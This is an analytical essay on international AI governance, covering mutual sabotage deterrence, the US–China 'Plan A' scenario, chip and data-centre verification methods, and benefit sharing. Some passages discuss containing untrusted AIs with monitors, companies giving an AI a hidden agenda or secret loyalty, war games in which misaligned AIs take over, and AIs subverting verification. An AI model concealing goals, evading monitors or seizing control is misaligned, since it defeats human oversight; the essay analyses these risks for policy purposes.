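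MAIM's biggest weakness is that states would struggle to tell when to strike. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and experts disagree about which step is the dangerous one. A state could wait too long for certainty, or strike early and destroy an ordinary upgrade. Agreed red lines and inspections would help, but they would require many of the same arrangements as a treaty, and MAIM was supposed to work without one.

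Sabotage also only delays the victim, which keeps its researchers, algorithms and probably a copy of the weights. A rival can strike again, but each strike on a nuclear power's territory risks war, which is why Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in a world of mutual sabotage. The lower rungs of the escalation ladder are less dangerous because they kill nobody and are easy to deny, but they are also the easiest to defend against.

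Finally, a government has to believe that the rival's project threatens its survival. The follow-up post accepts that a superintelligence would probably have to defeat nuclear deterrence to give its owner complete power. It calls this "a high bar" but describes several ways it might happen. A government that trusts its nuclear weapons to protect it has less reason to risk a war over a data centre. MAIM might well deter an open, state-run dash for superintelligence, but it seems much less useful for governing a dozen companies whose AI systems each improve slightly every month.

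### The four principles of Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, proposes formalizing this kind of vulnerability in an agreement. In this detailed scenario, the United States and China make a deal called Plan A in 2029. *AI 2040* recommends the deal and forecasts the events that follow from it. In the post announcing the scenario, also titled *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) write that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal, rather than in 2040 as it does in the scenario.

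Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the project and used to work at OpenAI, sets out the deal's four principles in the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The most important is to gain time, so the parties ban an intelligence explosion. Development continues at roughly the pace of the past two decades, under a ceiling on capability that both countries raise together. Most of the improvement comes from adding compute, because the parties hold back new algorithms.

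Under the next principle, total research transparency, data centres that train models publish logs of everything they do, including the models' designs and the methods used to train and align them. Model weights stay secret, and so do conversations with customers, who are served from separate data centres. Kokotajlo thinks this would speed up safety research and make it harder for a company to give its AI a hidden agenda. It would also expose cheating sooner than ordinary auditing, since a company audited once a month could misbehave between visits. Some of his co-authors thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough.

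The third principle is to let others catch up, until dozens of companies around the world are at the frontier. This should follow from the first two principles, because the leaders are moving slowly and publishing their recipes. The race models suggest that so many projects would be dangerous, but Plan A argues that a six-month lead is worth much less if nobody can use it to start an intelligence explosion, so companies have less reason to cut corners.

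The last principle is to make progress reversible, by letting each side destroy the compute that the other has added since the deal. Kokotajlo suggests two methods and would use both:

- New American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from China, and new Chinese chips would need a code from the United States.
- The United States would put its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China would put its own in a country such as Canada. Either power could then seize the other's data centres without attacking its territory.

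Kokotajlo expects that staff about to lose a data centre would wreck the chips, which would have the same result. This arrangement is called mutually assured compute destruction. The losses should be large enough that nobody destroys compute over a tariff dispute, but the deaths few enough that doing so does not start a world war. The host countries would need a reason to accept the risk. They might get jobs, part ownership and some real influence, since they could seize the data centres too.

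### From the 2029 deal to superintelligence

In the scenario, AI becomes the main issue in the 2028 American presidential election. The next president offers China a deal, and both countries stop new training for about six months in 2029. They convert existing data centres so that these can run models but not train them, and start building open data centres for training. *Plan A* (Larsen 2026), a list of questions for further research, explains that training resumes in January 2030 because the parties have become confident that nobody can steal the weights. Without that confidence, they could extend the pause.

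Over the next year or two, other countries that have large AI programmes or host parts of the chip industry join, forming a group called the Consortium. Capabilities then rise until the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts in nearly every profession. The Consortium holds capabilities at that level for about five years.

These experts do not have to be trustworthy at first. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* on his blog Astral Codex Ten that safety at this stage depends mainly on containment. The models run in guarded data centres whose connections are too slow for anyone to copy the weights out. Other companies' and countries' AIs watch them, and people read their reasoning. The parties use them for alignment research and gradually trust them with more of it. By then most Americans have no job and live on a public dividend.

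Around 2040, once the parties are convinced that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs control of what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. A president would still set policy, but an aligned AI would control the nuclear missiles and refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. The AIs then build superintelligence. He says this happens quickly mostly for the sake of the story, and that if the AIs wanted to wait until 2100 to be sure, people should let them.

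The proposed delay is roughly a decade because the deal would probably weaken with time. A longer delay would give a covert project a better chance of catching up, and cheaper training would make such projects harder to find. But the schedule is flexible, and the pause can last indefinitely if nobody solves alignment.

*Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review, describes the scenario as halfway between a science fiction story and a proposed treaty. The treaty is easier to defend than the story. The scenario shows how the parts of the deal might fit together, but its later chapters depend on governments making many wise decisions in a row.

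### Why there is no global regulator

Under Plan A, each country regulates its own companies while the others watch. Kokotajlo gives the example of a Chinese company that develops a way for AI to learn continuously on the job. This would make the AI much more capable and might break existing safety methods. Outsiders would notice the work in the published logs, and experts and rival companies would argue about it in public. If the Chinese regulator allowed it anyway, the United States could plead, impose tariffs or threaten to exclude China from the Olympics. It would destroy China's new compute only if it thought the danger was extreme.

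Kokotajlo is frustrated that critics say the authors want a world regulator. The authors rejected that idea because they fear concentrated power, and a body that decided what every AI could do would have a great deal of it. They also did not want either superpower to be able to approve or forbid all development. Under their system, the more a project frightens other countries, the less likely it is to continue.

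The drawback is that the deal has no procedure for settling disputes. Treaties usually narrow what their members can fight about. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a process for resolving complaints so that countries don't have to settle each one by force. Under this deal, governments would agree to make each other's economies vulnerable before agreeing on what they may do with AI. The paper considers adding more structure and decides against it, but welcomes a better design.

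This may be hard to fix. Any voting rule that satisfied the United States would probably give it too much influence for China's liking, and vice versa. But omitting the rule doesn't resolve the disagreement. A committee that met regularly and had to hear a complaint before anyone destroyed a rival's compute would at least slow a crisis down without becoming a regulator.

### Plan A against plans B, C, D and S

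The scenario compares Plan A with four other choices the United States could make.

| Plan | What happens | The authors' main objection |
|---|---|---|
| D ("do nothing") | Companies race through the intelligence explosion as fast as they can | People lose control of AI, or a few people gain control of everything |
| C ("burn the lead") | The United States regulates, but only enough to stay ahead of China | Safety rules can cost no more than a few months |
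| B | As in plan C, and the United States also tries to hold back China's AI, possibly by sabotage | The race continues and the conflict gets worse |
| S ("shut it all down") | Nobody may create new models, but people keep using existing ones | The halt probably does not last, and the race then resumes |
| A | The United States and China slow down together and publish their research | Regulators may approve something dangerous |

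Plans B, C and D can also begin with negotiations. In the plans as written, the talks fail because the United States will not let China check US compliance.

The authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. Kokotajlo estimates a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if they do, and compares it to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Together, these figures give a 4–17% chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe. Kokotajlo gives no matching figures for the other plans, but thinks AIs would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions.

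The project has also run about 100 war games, in which people play governments, companies and AIs. About ten began with a US–Chinese agreement in principle to do something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. In the other games, the great powers quite often agreed to a shutdown, but usually too late. At least one of the Plan A games failed after the players restricted compute without opening up research. They made little progress on safety in several years, then a new government removed the limits and misaligned AIs took over. The games are weak evidence for Plan A, because the ones that tested it assumed the hardest step, the agreement, and the person playing the AIs decided whether they were aligned.

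The choice between A and S is closer than the others. Kokotajlo prefers A mainly because he doubts that a halt would survive several changes of government. If it collapsed, the race would resume, and the world would have learned little about how to build AI safely. Plan A also lets the legal projects stay ahead of any covert one. He might switch to S if he came to think a deal could last for decades. One opponent of A, writing in *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, argues that political momentum already favours S and calls the handover to AI after little more than a decade "indescribably abhorrent".

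Supporters of S also disagree with the AI Futures Project about what to do with extra time. In the online discussion of the scenario, one supporter proposed using it to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide about superintelligence. The AI Futures Project replied that improving the whole population would almost certainly take more than 30 years, and that a few cleverer people might race faster.

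Larsen lists three more plans that might rival Plan A: an international project like CERN, an arms control agreement for AI chips, and a version of Plan A that begins with American regulation. Kokotajlo now prefers the last. A government that had already restrained its own companies would be more credible when it asked China to do the same, and it would not lose months in negotiations. He suggests requiring American companies to spend 80% of their compute on serving customers and only 20% on research and training, which he guesses would slow progress by a quarter to a half. He argues that China would gain little because it copies many of its ideas from American companies.

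### Would both governments sign?

Kokotajlo thinks China probably would not sign today, because it does not take loss of control very seriously and believes that time is on its side. He expects it to change its mind if it sees more accidents, or if it realises that it will stay behind because America has more compute. But China leads in electricity, batteries and industrial robots, and its models are only months behind, so its leaders may never conclude that they are losing. The authors reply that if China catches up, the United States will have more reason to want a deal, since the side falling behind is usually keener on one.

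This works only if at least one side is worried and the other is willing to listen, and neither will sign if both expect to win.

The United States would give up its lead in algorithms, although it would keep more compute than China throughout the scenario. Kokotajlo considers this a small loss because he assumes that Chinese intelligence already steals most of what American companies discover. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, considers it more serious because, if the deal collapsed after several years, China would have caught up in algorithms and probably in chipmaking, and might win the race that followed.

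Each government would also have to worry that the other might destroy its compute for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If the Chinese economy came to depend less on AI than the American one, China could gain an advantage by triggering the mutual destruction. China might fear that an erratic American president would trigger it. As with MAIM, there would be no clear signal of whether the destruction was justified.

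One reader of the launch post doubted that private companies would still be involved, arguing that a president who believed in superintelligence would be more likely to nationalise them than to leave them in charge of it. The dozens of projects in Plan A might then shrink to one per government, with far less competition inside each country.

### Would anyone destroy the compute?

Davidson's central objection is that Plan A fills the world with "dry tinder", meaning compute that could fuel a rapid intelligence explosion. Total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033. Plan A estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so one that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033. The governments would then have very little time to detect a violation and respond.

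A violator could use that time to copy its weights and research out of the data centre, disable the codes or send troops to defend the building. Davidson suggests keeping each country's armed forces away from its own data centres and training AIs everywhere to refuse to look for weaknesses in the verification system.

Giving rivals the power to destroy each other's compute is harder with more countries at the frontier. If European companies caught up, some of their data centres might have to be within American reach and others within Chinese reach. The United States would then need China's help to destroy all of Europe's compute, and China and Europe could race together. Letting dozens of companies catch up therefore conflicts with letting rivals destroy each other's compute.

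Even a government that could respond in time might choose not to. Under Plan A, the fear of retaliation that prevents attacks in a nuclear standoff could stop a country from punishing a cheat, since it would expect to lose its own data centres in return. It might also end up further behind. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20%. If they destroyed each other's data centres, they would have only their stored chips from before the deal, of which the United States holds 80% and China 8%. China's compute would fall from more than half of the United States' to a tenth.

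Some invented numbers show how the threat weakens. Suppose an American sprint that went badly would do China 100 units of harm, and destroying everyone's new compute in 2031 would do it 20. China should then destroy the compute if it thinks the chance of the sprint going badly is above 20%. By 2038, when much more of the economy depends on AI, destruction might do China 60 units of harm, which would raise the threshold to 60%. If the Americans had already copied their model elsewhere, so that destruction removed only half the danger, the threshold would be 40% in 2031, and by 2038 destruction would not be worth it even if the sprint were certain to go badly.

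Forethought adds that governments would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the violator could quickly rebuild. That would mean giving up most of the physical economy. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically if they detect a violation. This would make the threat believable, but a false alarm could wreck several economies before anybody could stop the bombing.

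In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo agrees that governments might lose their nerve, but says that the high cost is intentional and that governments would accept it if they were frightened enough. If they were not, he argues, the danger would presumably be smaller, and the world would still have gained several years of safety research. This is a fair argument for Plan A over doing nothing, but it is less reassuring if governments stay calm because they have misjudged the risk, which Kokotajlo considers the plan's most likely failure.

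Davidson would rather ban new data centres and chip factories and let algorithms improve slowly. If that deal broke down, a violator would first have to build the compute, which takes time. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative, but points out that algorithms, unlike chips, can't be destroyed once they exist. Extra compute could also let developers use safer methods that are, say, ten times less efficient, and existing safety techniques are more likely to fail on new kinds of AI than on larger versions of familiar ones. Davidson is unsure which approach is safer but would start by letting algorithms improve, because governments could add data centres later but would be very reluctant to tear them down.

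### Closed weights, private use and open recipes

Plan A would make public almost everything about how to build an AI except the finished model. It would ban new advanced models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. Such models let a small company or a cautious citizen use AI on their own computers, where no government or large provider can watch. Even people who never use them this way benefit from having the option, much as they benefit from strong encryption.

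The authors support the ban because anyone with the weights can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, and terrorists might then use the model to engineer a pandemic. But they think the plan would still work fairly well without the ban, and that better defences against disease might prevent the worst outcomes by the early 2030s.

The ban makes monitoring data centres more worrying, because people would have nowhere else to run advanced AI. By the 2030s in the scenario, almost every business plan, political campaign and private question would pass through these data centres. The plan would let some services delete customers' data. But the strictest guarantee covers at most the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips, while the equivalent of up to 100 billion could run without that guarantee.

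The authors reply that surveillance would be worse under plans B, C and D, where fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI. Under Plan A, companies with similar models could compete on privacy. Kokotajlo also hopes for auditing tools that check one thing, such as whether a customer is building a weapon, and then delete themselves. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, accepts that the plan has real drawbacks but objects to calling such measures authoritarian.

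Competition might help where governments allow it, but nothing enforces the privacy rules. China would want to stop the United States from training a dangerous AI, but it would have no similar reason to stop it from reading Americans' conversations, especially if China wanted to read its own citizens'. National law would need to protect privacy separately, and independent courts would need to uphold that protection.

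Openness also gives covert projects the latest methods. One critic in the scenario's online discussion fears that researchers who can publish freely will eventually find a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware, which would make control of large data centres useless. Like Scher and colleagues, this critic would make it a crime to spread such knowledge. The AI Futures Project replied that its plan tries to slow the development of algorithms, and that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge whether an AI is safe. It is open to stricter rules if governments want them and somebody can reduce that harm.

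Another participant pointed out that if American and Chinese officials supervised each other's laboratories but published nothing, both governments would learn of any breakthrough. Each could then use it secretly, and neither public would know it existed.

Kokotajlo's broader reply is that anyone who fears small covert projects should fear large legal ones even more. If a hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years, a leading company with far more compute could do so within months unless someone slowed it down. This is a good argument for a deal, but it does not show that the deal should include publishing everything. A commenter in the Alignment Forum's discussion of *AI 2040* notes that publication is hard to reverse. Governments could never take back an algorithm that had helped a covert project, but they could begin by sharing research with a wide group of vetted outside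 experts and publish more later.

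## Checking compliance in each case

Under Plan A, rivals would check each other partly by publishing their research. If an agreement lets them keep more secret, they need other ways to find out who is training what. The tools are much the same whether states permit zero, one or many projects, but how much states have to prove with them depends on how many projects are permitted.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how long each tool would take to develop. The table gives these estimates, which assume that the cheater is a government willing to spend billions of dollars to avoid detection.

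| Tool | What it can show | Development time | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns which chips, and where they are | Under 1 year | A country's total computing power and the location of its data centres |
| Counting chips on site | The declared chips are still there | Under 1 year | The inside of the building and whatever else is in it |
| Limits on network links | A group of chips cannot join a large training run | Under 1 year | Very little, because nobody reads the code |
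| Location signals from chips | Roughly where a chip is | 2–4 years | Its approximate position |
| Repeating part of the declared work | The chips did what the owner's log claims | 1–5 years | Code and model weights, unless a trusted site keeps them secret |
| Secure processors attached to chips | What a chip is doing, or whether it has permission | 2–5 years | In principle, only whether the chip is within the rules |
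| Satellite images | Construction of data centres and power plants | Under 1 year | Nothing the owner could have refused to show |

### Registers and declared sites

New chips are fairly easy to register because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, and each company along the supply chain can record where it sends them. Older chips are harder to register because companies sold millions of them without any central record.

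Smuggling makes the starting point even less certain. *AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025), by the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Even 10,000 H100s could reach the halt treaties' cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day. CNAS (2025) attributes the uncertainty partly to the US export control agency, whose enforcement budget has shrunk in real terms while its duties have grown.

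States would also declare their data centres. The United States may soon have a partial list from an energy survey. On 27 November its Energy Information Administration proposed an annual survey of electricity use at every data centre of one megawatt or more, with about 1,400 respondents, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). One megawatt runs roughly 700 H100s, including their servers and cooling, so the survey would cover every site that needs a licence under the certification scheme, which starts at 1,000 chips. It would miss most of the small clusters covered by the strictest halt treaty, which starts just above 16 chips.

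### Inspectors in the building

Inspectors can check a declaration without counting every chip. If a data centre has declared 100,000 chips and 1,000 are missing, inspectors who look for 300 chips picked at random from the register have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. For the same chance, they need to look for about 3,000 chips if 100 are missing, and about 17,000 if 16 are missing. Inspectors therefore have to check far more chips when an agreement can't tolerate even small losses.

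Between visits, cameras could watch the chips and joint teams could watch the gates, as American and Russian inspectors did at missile factories under START. Monitoring is easier if the building contains nothing else of military value. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) advises governments to start keeping AI data centres away from sensitive equipment now, so that inspections are less of a threat later.

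Counting chips shows that an owner still has them, but not what the chips are being used for. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising quick remedy is to limit the network links between chips. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups.

This works because training usually needs far more communication than answering customers does. In ordinary training of a model with 100 billion weights, each group has to share an update for every weight at every step, which is about 200 gigabytes per step. A group that answers customers might send out 100,000 short pieces of text a second, or 0.4 megabytes a second. If the link were only fast enough for the text, a single training step would take nearly six days, and training takes many thousands of steps.

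To check a limit on network communication, inspectors need to see only cables and network equipment. But a limit tight enough to prevent training would also rule out services that generate images or video, and it could stop working if newer training methods, which need less communication, improve enough.

### Hardware that reports what chips do

A chip can report its location by answering a timed signal. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes one millisecond, the chip is at most 100 kilometres from the sender. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because the network could have caused the delay. The chip also needs a secret key to prove its identity, and a thief who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place.

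Nvidia plans to require location checks from companies outside the United States that rent out its chips. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the company has given no start date, and that the checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That can show that a chip is in Singapore rather than Shanghai, but not which building it is in. The 100,000 chips covered are about half a percent of the 20.2 million that *How to Catch a GPU* counted.

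Showing what a chip is doing is much harder, since training a model and running one both consist of simple arithmetic. The owner could log every job. Inspectors would confirm as many of the logged jobs as they could, then check that the unconfirmed chip time was too little for a forbidden training run.

In the scheme Harack and colleagues describe, the data centre produces a short code from the data and software used in each job. The code (a cryptographic commitment) reveals nothing about them, but it would no longer match them if somebody later changed them. The owner then sends the real data to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together. The neutral centre confirms that the data match the code, checks whether the job followed the rules, and reports only the result. Scher and Thiergart propose that it repeat small segments of a training run to see whether the results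 match the owner's log.

Both sides would have to trust this neutral data centre with some of their most valuable secrets. Developing a realistic plan for building one is among the open research problems that Harack and colleagues list.

Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about the equipment that would produce the codes. A device in the network cables might take as little as several months to design and install. New features inside AI chips would take years, and a rival could not be sure what else the designers had put in the chips, because examining the full structure of an advanced chip destroys it. Some existing chips can already run a program while hiding its data from the operator, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that these chips would withstand an attack by a major state.

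Engineers began testing some of these ideas in 2026. The hardware firm Amodo is building a pilot that records network traffic on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and reruns some of the computation, according to its article *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a set of H100 servers on which a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. That team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes. The article gives no results for either project, and both are far smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips.

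The AI companies want this work to go faster. In July, leading figures from all the major developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies want neutral, government-backed checks that apply to all of them at once.

### Spies and whistleblowers

Satellite images can reveal a large building project, but it is hard to tell from them whether a data centre is for AI or ordinary computing. Scher and Thiergart think a search for secret sites might find those with more than 50,000 AI chips. Smaller sites are too easy to hide among other computers, so Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on tracking the chips. Intelligence is still useful for checking whether a country has left something off its declaration, because gathering it doesn't require that country's help.

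Employees can reveal things that no sensor can detect, such as a plan to cheat next year. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well. Harack and colleagues think governments could set these up quickly, but consider people too unreliable for an agreement to depend on them alone.

Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a secret project when more people know about it. Suppose, for illustration, that each member independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting the project in a given year. A project with 500 people then has a 92% chance of being exposed within a year, and one with 50 people a 22% chance. In a dictatorship, each member's chance of reporting might be close to zero. Whistleblowing will also become less useful as AI does more of the research, because a hidden project will need fewer people.

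### What each case has to prove

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adapts an International Atomic Energy Agency framework that separates checks on declared activities, hidden activities at known sites, and hidden sites. The table applies this division to the main agreements.

| Agreement | Declared activities | Known sites | Hidden sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt with large data centres switched off | None at those sites | Confirm that the power is off | Find almost all of them |
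| Halt with existing models in use | Confirm that chips only run models or do small, approved training | Rule out even a few hours of hidden training | Find almost all of them |
| Monopoly that holds every large cluster | Members check the project they own | None outside the project | Find any that could threaten its lead |
| Monopoly alongside ordinary data centres | As above, and confirm that other sites stay below the limit | Rule out hidden training above the limit | Find any that could threaten its lead |
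| Several licensed projects | Tell permitted training from forbidden training | Keep hidden training within an agreed margin | Find any that could overtake the licensed projects |
| Closed club without limits on its members | Little or none inside the club | Mostly outside the club | Track exports and look for new projects |

At known sites, a lower compute limit is much harder to verify. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could do about 3,000 training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. To prove that it did none, its owner would have to account for all but 0.03% of the chips' time. The owner could leave about 3% unexplained with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, and a third with the limit of 10²⁷ FLOP in the Intelsat-style plan.

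Honest records may not be accurate enough for the strictest limit. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP that took 1.5 × 10²⁵, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. The difference is five times the halt's cap. Limits on network links avoid this problem because they make large training runs impractical regardless of how the owner keeps its records.

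*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, argues that a treaty to pause AI training today would probably require switching off the data centres, with inspectors and satellites to check compliance. Better tools would let the data centres come back on. A shutdown does seem necessary for a strict halt, although network limits might allow some text services to continue. It is simple to check that a building has no power, but a shutdown would harm hospitals and businesses that depend on AI.

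A halt on research would require another layer of checks. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises a list of possible measures that includes tracking important AI researchers and monitoring their computers. A chip register can't do either, so governments would still have to watch individual people, however careful their hardware scheme was.

With several licensed projects, inspectors have to judge what kind of training each company is doing, which requires much more knowledge of its work than proving that nobody is training. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log who used each chip, for which model and for what purpose, then publish the share of compute that went to making AI more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%.

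Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method could not verify a slowdown against companies determined to evade it. They think tougher audits could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the chips' time, a company that reported 20% might be using 26%, which still leaves a substantial slowdown. But at the data centre with 100,000 H100s, the same error could hide about 180 of the training runs that a halt forbids, so an audit that is good enough for licensed projects may be useless for a halt.

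Licences that depend on a model's abilities need another kind of check. Inspectors have to know that the model they test is the one the company uses, and that the tests reveal everything it can do. Scher and Thiergart think that secure hardware nearly solves the problem of confirming which model is being tested, in theory, but it cannot make up for immature tests.

### Does a monopoly need the least invasive monitoring?

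Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that an international monopoly would require less invasive monitoring than an agreement that relies on inspecting everyone's AI development. If one project holds all the large clusters, inspectors elsewhere only have to count chips, without reading code or learning trade secrets. If the project is also far ahead, an undetected small cluster does less harm than it would under a halt.

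Harack and colleagues find that states could already verify compliance with an agreement to pool AI resources, because a shared institution usually gives its members enough information to see how it uses those resources. They do not think states could yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but they expect this to become possible with five years of serious effort.

But pooling some chips doesn't mean giving up the rest. If people everywhere can use AI, demand for data centres to run it will be high. Unless the project runs all of them, inspectors have to show that the others are not training a rival model. They would need the same network limits or job logs as under a halt, though with a less demanding threshold. MAGIC avoids this only by relying on cloud companies to check themselves.

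Some of the monitoring also moves inside the project. Its members need to know whether the host has copied the weights, given the AI a secret loyalty or used it against them. A halt doesn't require these checks. To be confident of the answers, a member would need access to the code and weights, the most sensitive material in the project. It might accept less access because it has a vote, but a vote gives it little protection against abuses it can't see.

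A closed club that puts no limits on its members is less invasive than a monopoly. Its members may continue to race, so it needs less inspection and can rely mostly on monitoring exports. The claim by Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore holds for a monopoly that owns nearly all the large clusters and includes every state that could build a rival. A monopoly that excluded China or the United States would have to monitor a great power that never agreed to inspection.

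Military sites are hard to check in every case. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the atomic agency's inspections apply largely to regional powers and that great powers have not accepted anything similarly invasive. START is a partial exception, though its inspectors counted missiles rather than software. Harack and colleagues suggest studying data centres built in shipping containers, which inspectors could check before an army moved them to a secret location. They expect detailed rules for AI weapons to remain very hard to verify even after five years of work.

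### Costs and hidden projects

Plan A argues that verification is affordable. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, report that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that states could declare. The first equipment would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. For the $20.6 billion cluster that the bridge powers' blueprint expects in 2028, the added cost would be between $21 million and $206 million. These costs are unlikely to prevent an agreement.

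The remaining 1% is more worrying. One percent of 20.2 million chips is about 200,000, twice as many as in a facility that *How to Catch a GPU* describes as difficult to hide. A cheat would probably have to scatter them. The 99% is also the share that states could declare if they were honest. About a million chips, or 5% of the total, might remain untraced.

Rodriguez and Cox report that a project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open projects, but their summary gives no figure for the lag. If the hidden project had 1% of the world's computing power and twelve companies shared the rest equally, each company would have about eight times as much. By a rough estimate based on the halt treaty's rate of algorithmic progress, the hidden project could then train a company's present model after about two years.

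Under Plan A, the companies would have advanced by then, though perhaps not far, because the deal holds them below a ceiling and makes their methods public. Under a halt, there would be no legal project to stay ahead of the hidden one. The same 1% might therefore be tolerable under Plan A but decisive under a halt.

Sceptics doubt that governments would accept the equipment at any price. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* reports, but disagrees with, their argument that countries would refuse any checks that might leak trade secrets. Network limits partly answer this objection because they reveal little. The objection is stronger against licensing several projects, where inspectors need to know what a company is training and why.

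In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya argues for more research on verification tools. Governments currently seem to think that racing is worth the risk, and being able to verify an agreement probably won't change their minds. But if an accident did change their minds, they might have only months to reach a deal, and most of the better tools take years to develop.

Scher and Thiergart also warn that their methods would probably fail if a superintelligent AI tried to subvert them. This matters least for a halt that starts early enough, since a halt is meant to stop anyone from building such a system. A monopoly or a group of licensed projects would have to keep improving its checks as its AI got better at defeating them.

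## Sharing the benefits in each case

Inspection discourages cheating by making it riskier, and sharing benefits helps by making compliance more valuable. In the earlier invented example, making compliance four times as valuable lowered the share of cheats that inspectors must catch from 75% to 50%. But if successful cheating is worth ten times as much as in that example, the same benefits lower the share only from 97% to 94%. Shared benefits can keep a state in the agreement if it would gain moderately by leaving, but they do little to keep one that expects to dominate the world by leaving.

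Few states could dominate the world, but the rest can undermine an arrangement that gives them nothing by leaving it, starting their own project, or quietly letting smugglers and hidden data centres operate on their territory. The Future of Life Institute expects many countries behind the frontier to join only if they get a share of the benefits.

A benefit deters cheating only if cheaters would lose it. Access to a model can deter cheating because the provider can cut it off overnight, but a published cure for a disease helps cheaters as much as anyone else. Revocable benefits are therefore better for enforcement. They also give the provider power over recipients, which is a reason for recipients to refuse them.

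### Use, income and a say

States can share the use of AI, the income from it, and a say in its direction. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) also includes the inputs for building AI, such as chips, data and training methods. Governments that want independence value these inputs highly, but most of the agreements discussed so far restrict at least some of them.

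Offering people the use of AI does little for those who can't afford it or get online. In January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which over a year was more than a fifth of the average income in a low-income country. About a third of the world's people had no reliable internet access. Money is more flexible, since a government can spend it on vaccines if it needs those more, but officials can also steal it.

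Few countries currently have much say in AI governance. Dennis and colleagues cite a UN count of which countries had joined seven major AI governance initiatives from outside the UN. Only the G7 countries, with 9% of the world's population, had joined all seven, and 118 countries had joined none. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reports that, in a separate index of 40 countries, only six had signed all five of the main safety declarations.

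*Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen, 2024) distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power. Giving aid or monitored access to a model leaves the balance of power between giver and recipient roughly unchanged, while granting control rights over the most advanced systems changes it. Justen doubts that benefits alone would persuade China to stop developing its own frontier AI, because the United States could later break its promise and leave China with nothing.

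| | Use of AI | Income | A say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Existing models, if they stay legal, and narrow AI | Taxes on existing services | When and how to lift the halt |
| Monopoly | Whatever the project releases | The profits of all frontier AI | Whatever votes the treaty grants |
| Several projects | Competing products | Spread among companies and their home countries | Through national regulators and share ownership |

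### The nuclear bargain

The main precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to seek them, and in return the nuclear powers promised to share civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency passes on technical knowledge and helps countries run their nuclear programmes safely.

In the early 1960s President John F. Kennedy warned of a vast increase in the number of nuclear-armed states within a decade, but it did not happen. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Stafford and Trager (2022) think help with civilian nuclear technology was an important reason why Egypt and Ukraine went without the bomb, though they accept that alliances with nuclear powers also held numbers down. *The IAEA Solution*, their paper, argues that AI powers could make a similar bargain, offering civilian help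 in exchange for restraint.

One drawback of the bargain is that civilian help can bring a country closer to a weapon. India, which never signed the treaty, made its first nuclear explosive in 1974 with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The treaty also left a lasting inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear states, which Dennis and colleagues say has become more contentious over time.

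Stafford and Trager test the idea in a model of two states racing to build transformative AI. Each discovery brings some benefit, but some also cause accidents that hurt both states. The leading state can offer to share its safer discoveries if the other stops pursuing dangerous ones.

Cash works less well in this model. If the leader pays every year, it will stop paying once it is too far ahead for the follower to catch up. The follower can foresee this, so it refuses the deal. If the leader pays everything at once, the follower can take the money and keep racing. Sharing knowledge avoids both problems because it keeps the follower close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honour the deal.

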